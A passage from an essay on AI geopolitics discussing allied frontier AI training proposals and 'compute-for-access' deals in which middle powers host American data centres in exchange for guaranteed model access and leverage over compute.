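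In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier AI together. Access to advanced chips would be a key reason to join and a strong reason to stay, since a departing member could lose access to the chips it would need to build frontier AI alone.

Leicht prefers a bargain with Washington to his own $500 billion project, at least for now. In what he calls compute-for-access deals, a middle power would host data centres for American developers in return for guaranteed access to their models. It would also try to become hard to replace elsewhere in the supply chain, for example in components, robots or the factories that turn AI discoveries into medicines.

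These deals are cheap for the host, because the American companies pay for most of the hardware. But a company can't guarantee access that its own government may forbid, as Anthropic's customers found out in June. The US government would also have to guarantee access, and the host would need some way to respond if the US broke that promise.

Hosting provides a little of that power. A country with 500 megawatts of OpenAI's data centres would hold about 9% of the capacity the company expected to have at the end of 2026, and it could switch off the electricity. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think that even a single-digit percentage of the world's AI compute could give a country or bloc real influence if it could credibly threaten to take that share offline. The threat would be strongest while chips and power were scarce, and would weaken as the company built elsewhere. A host should therefore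 ask for long-term access guarantees before construction begins, when a delay of even a few months would cost the company a lot.
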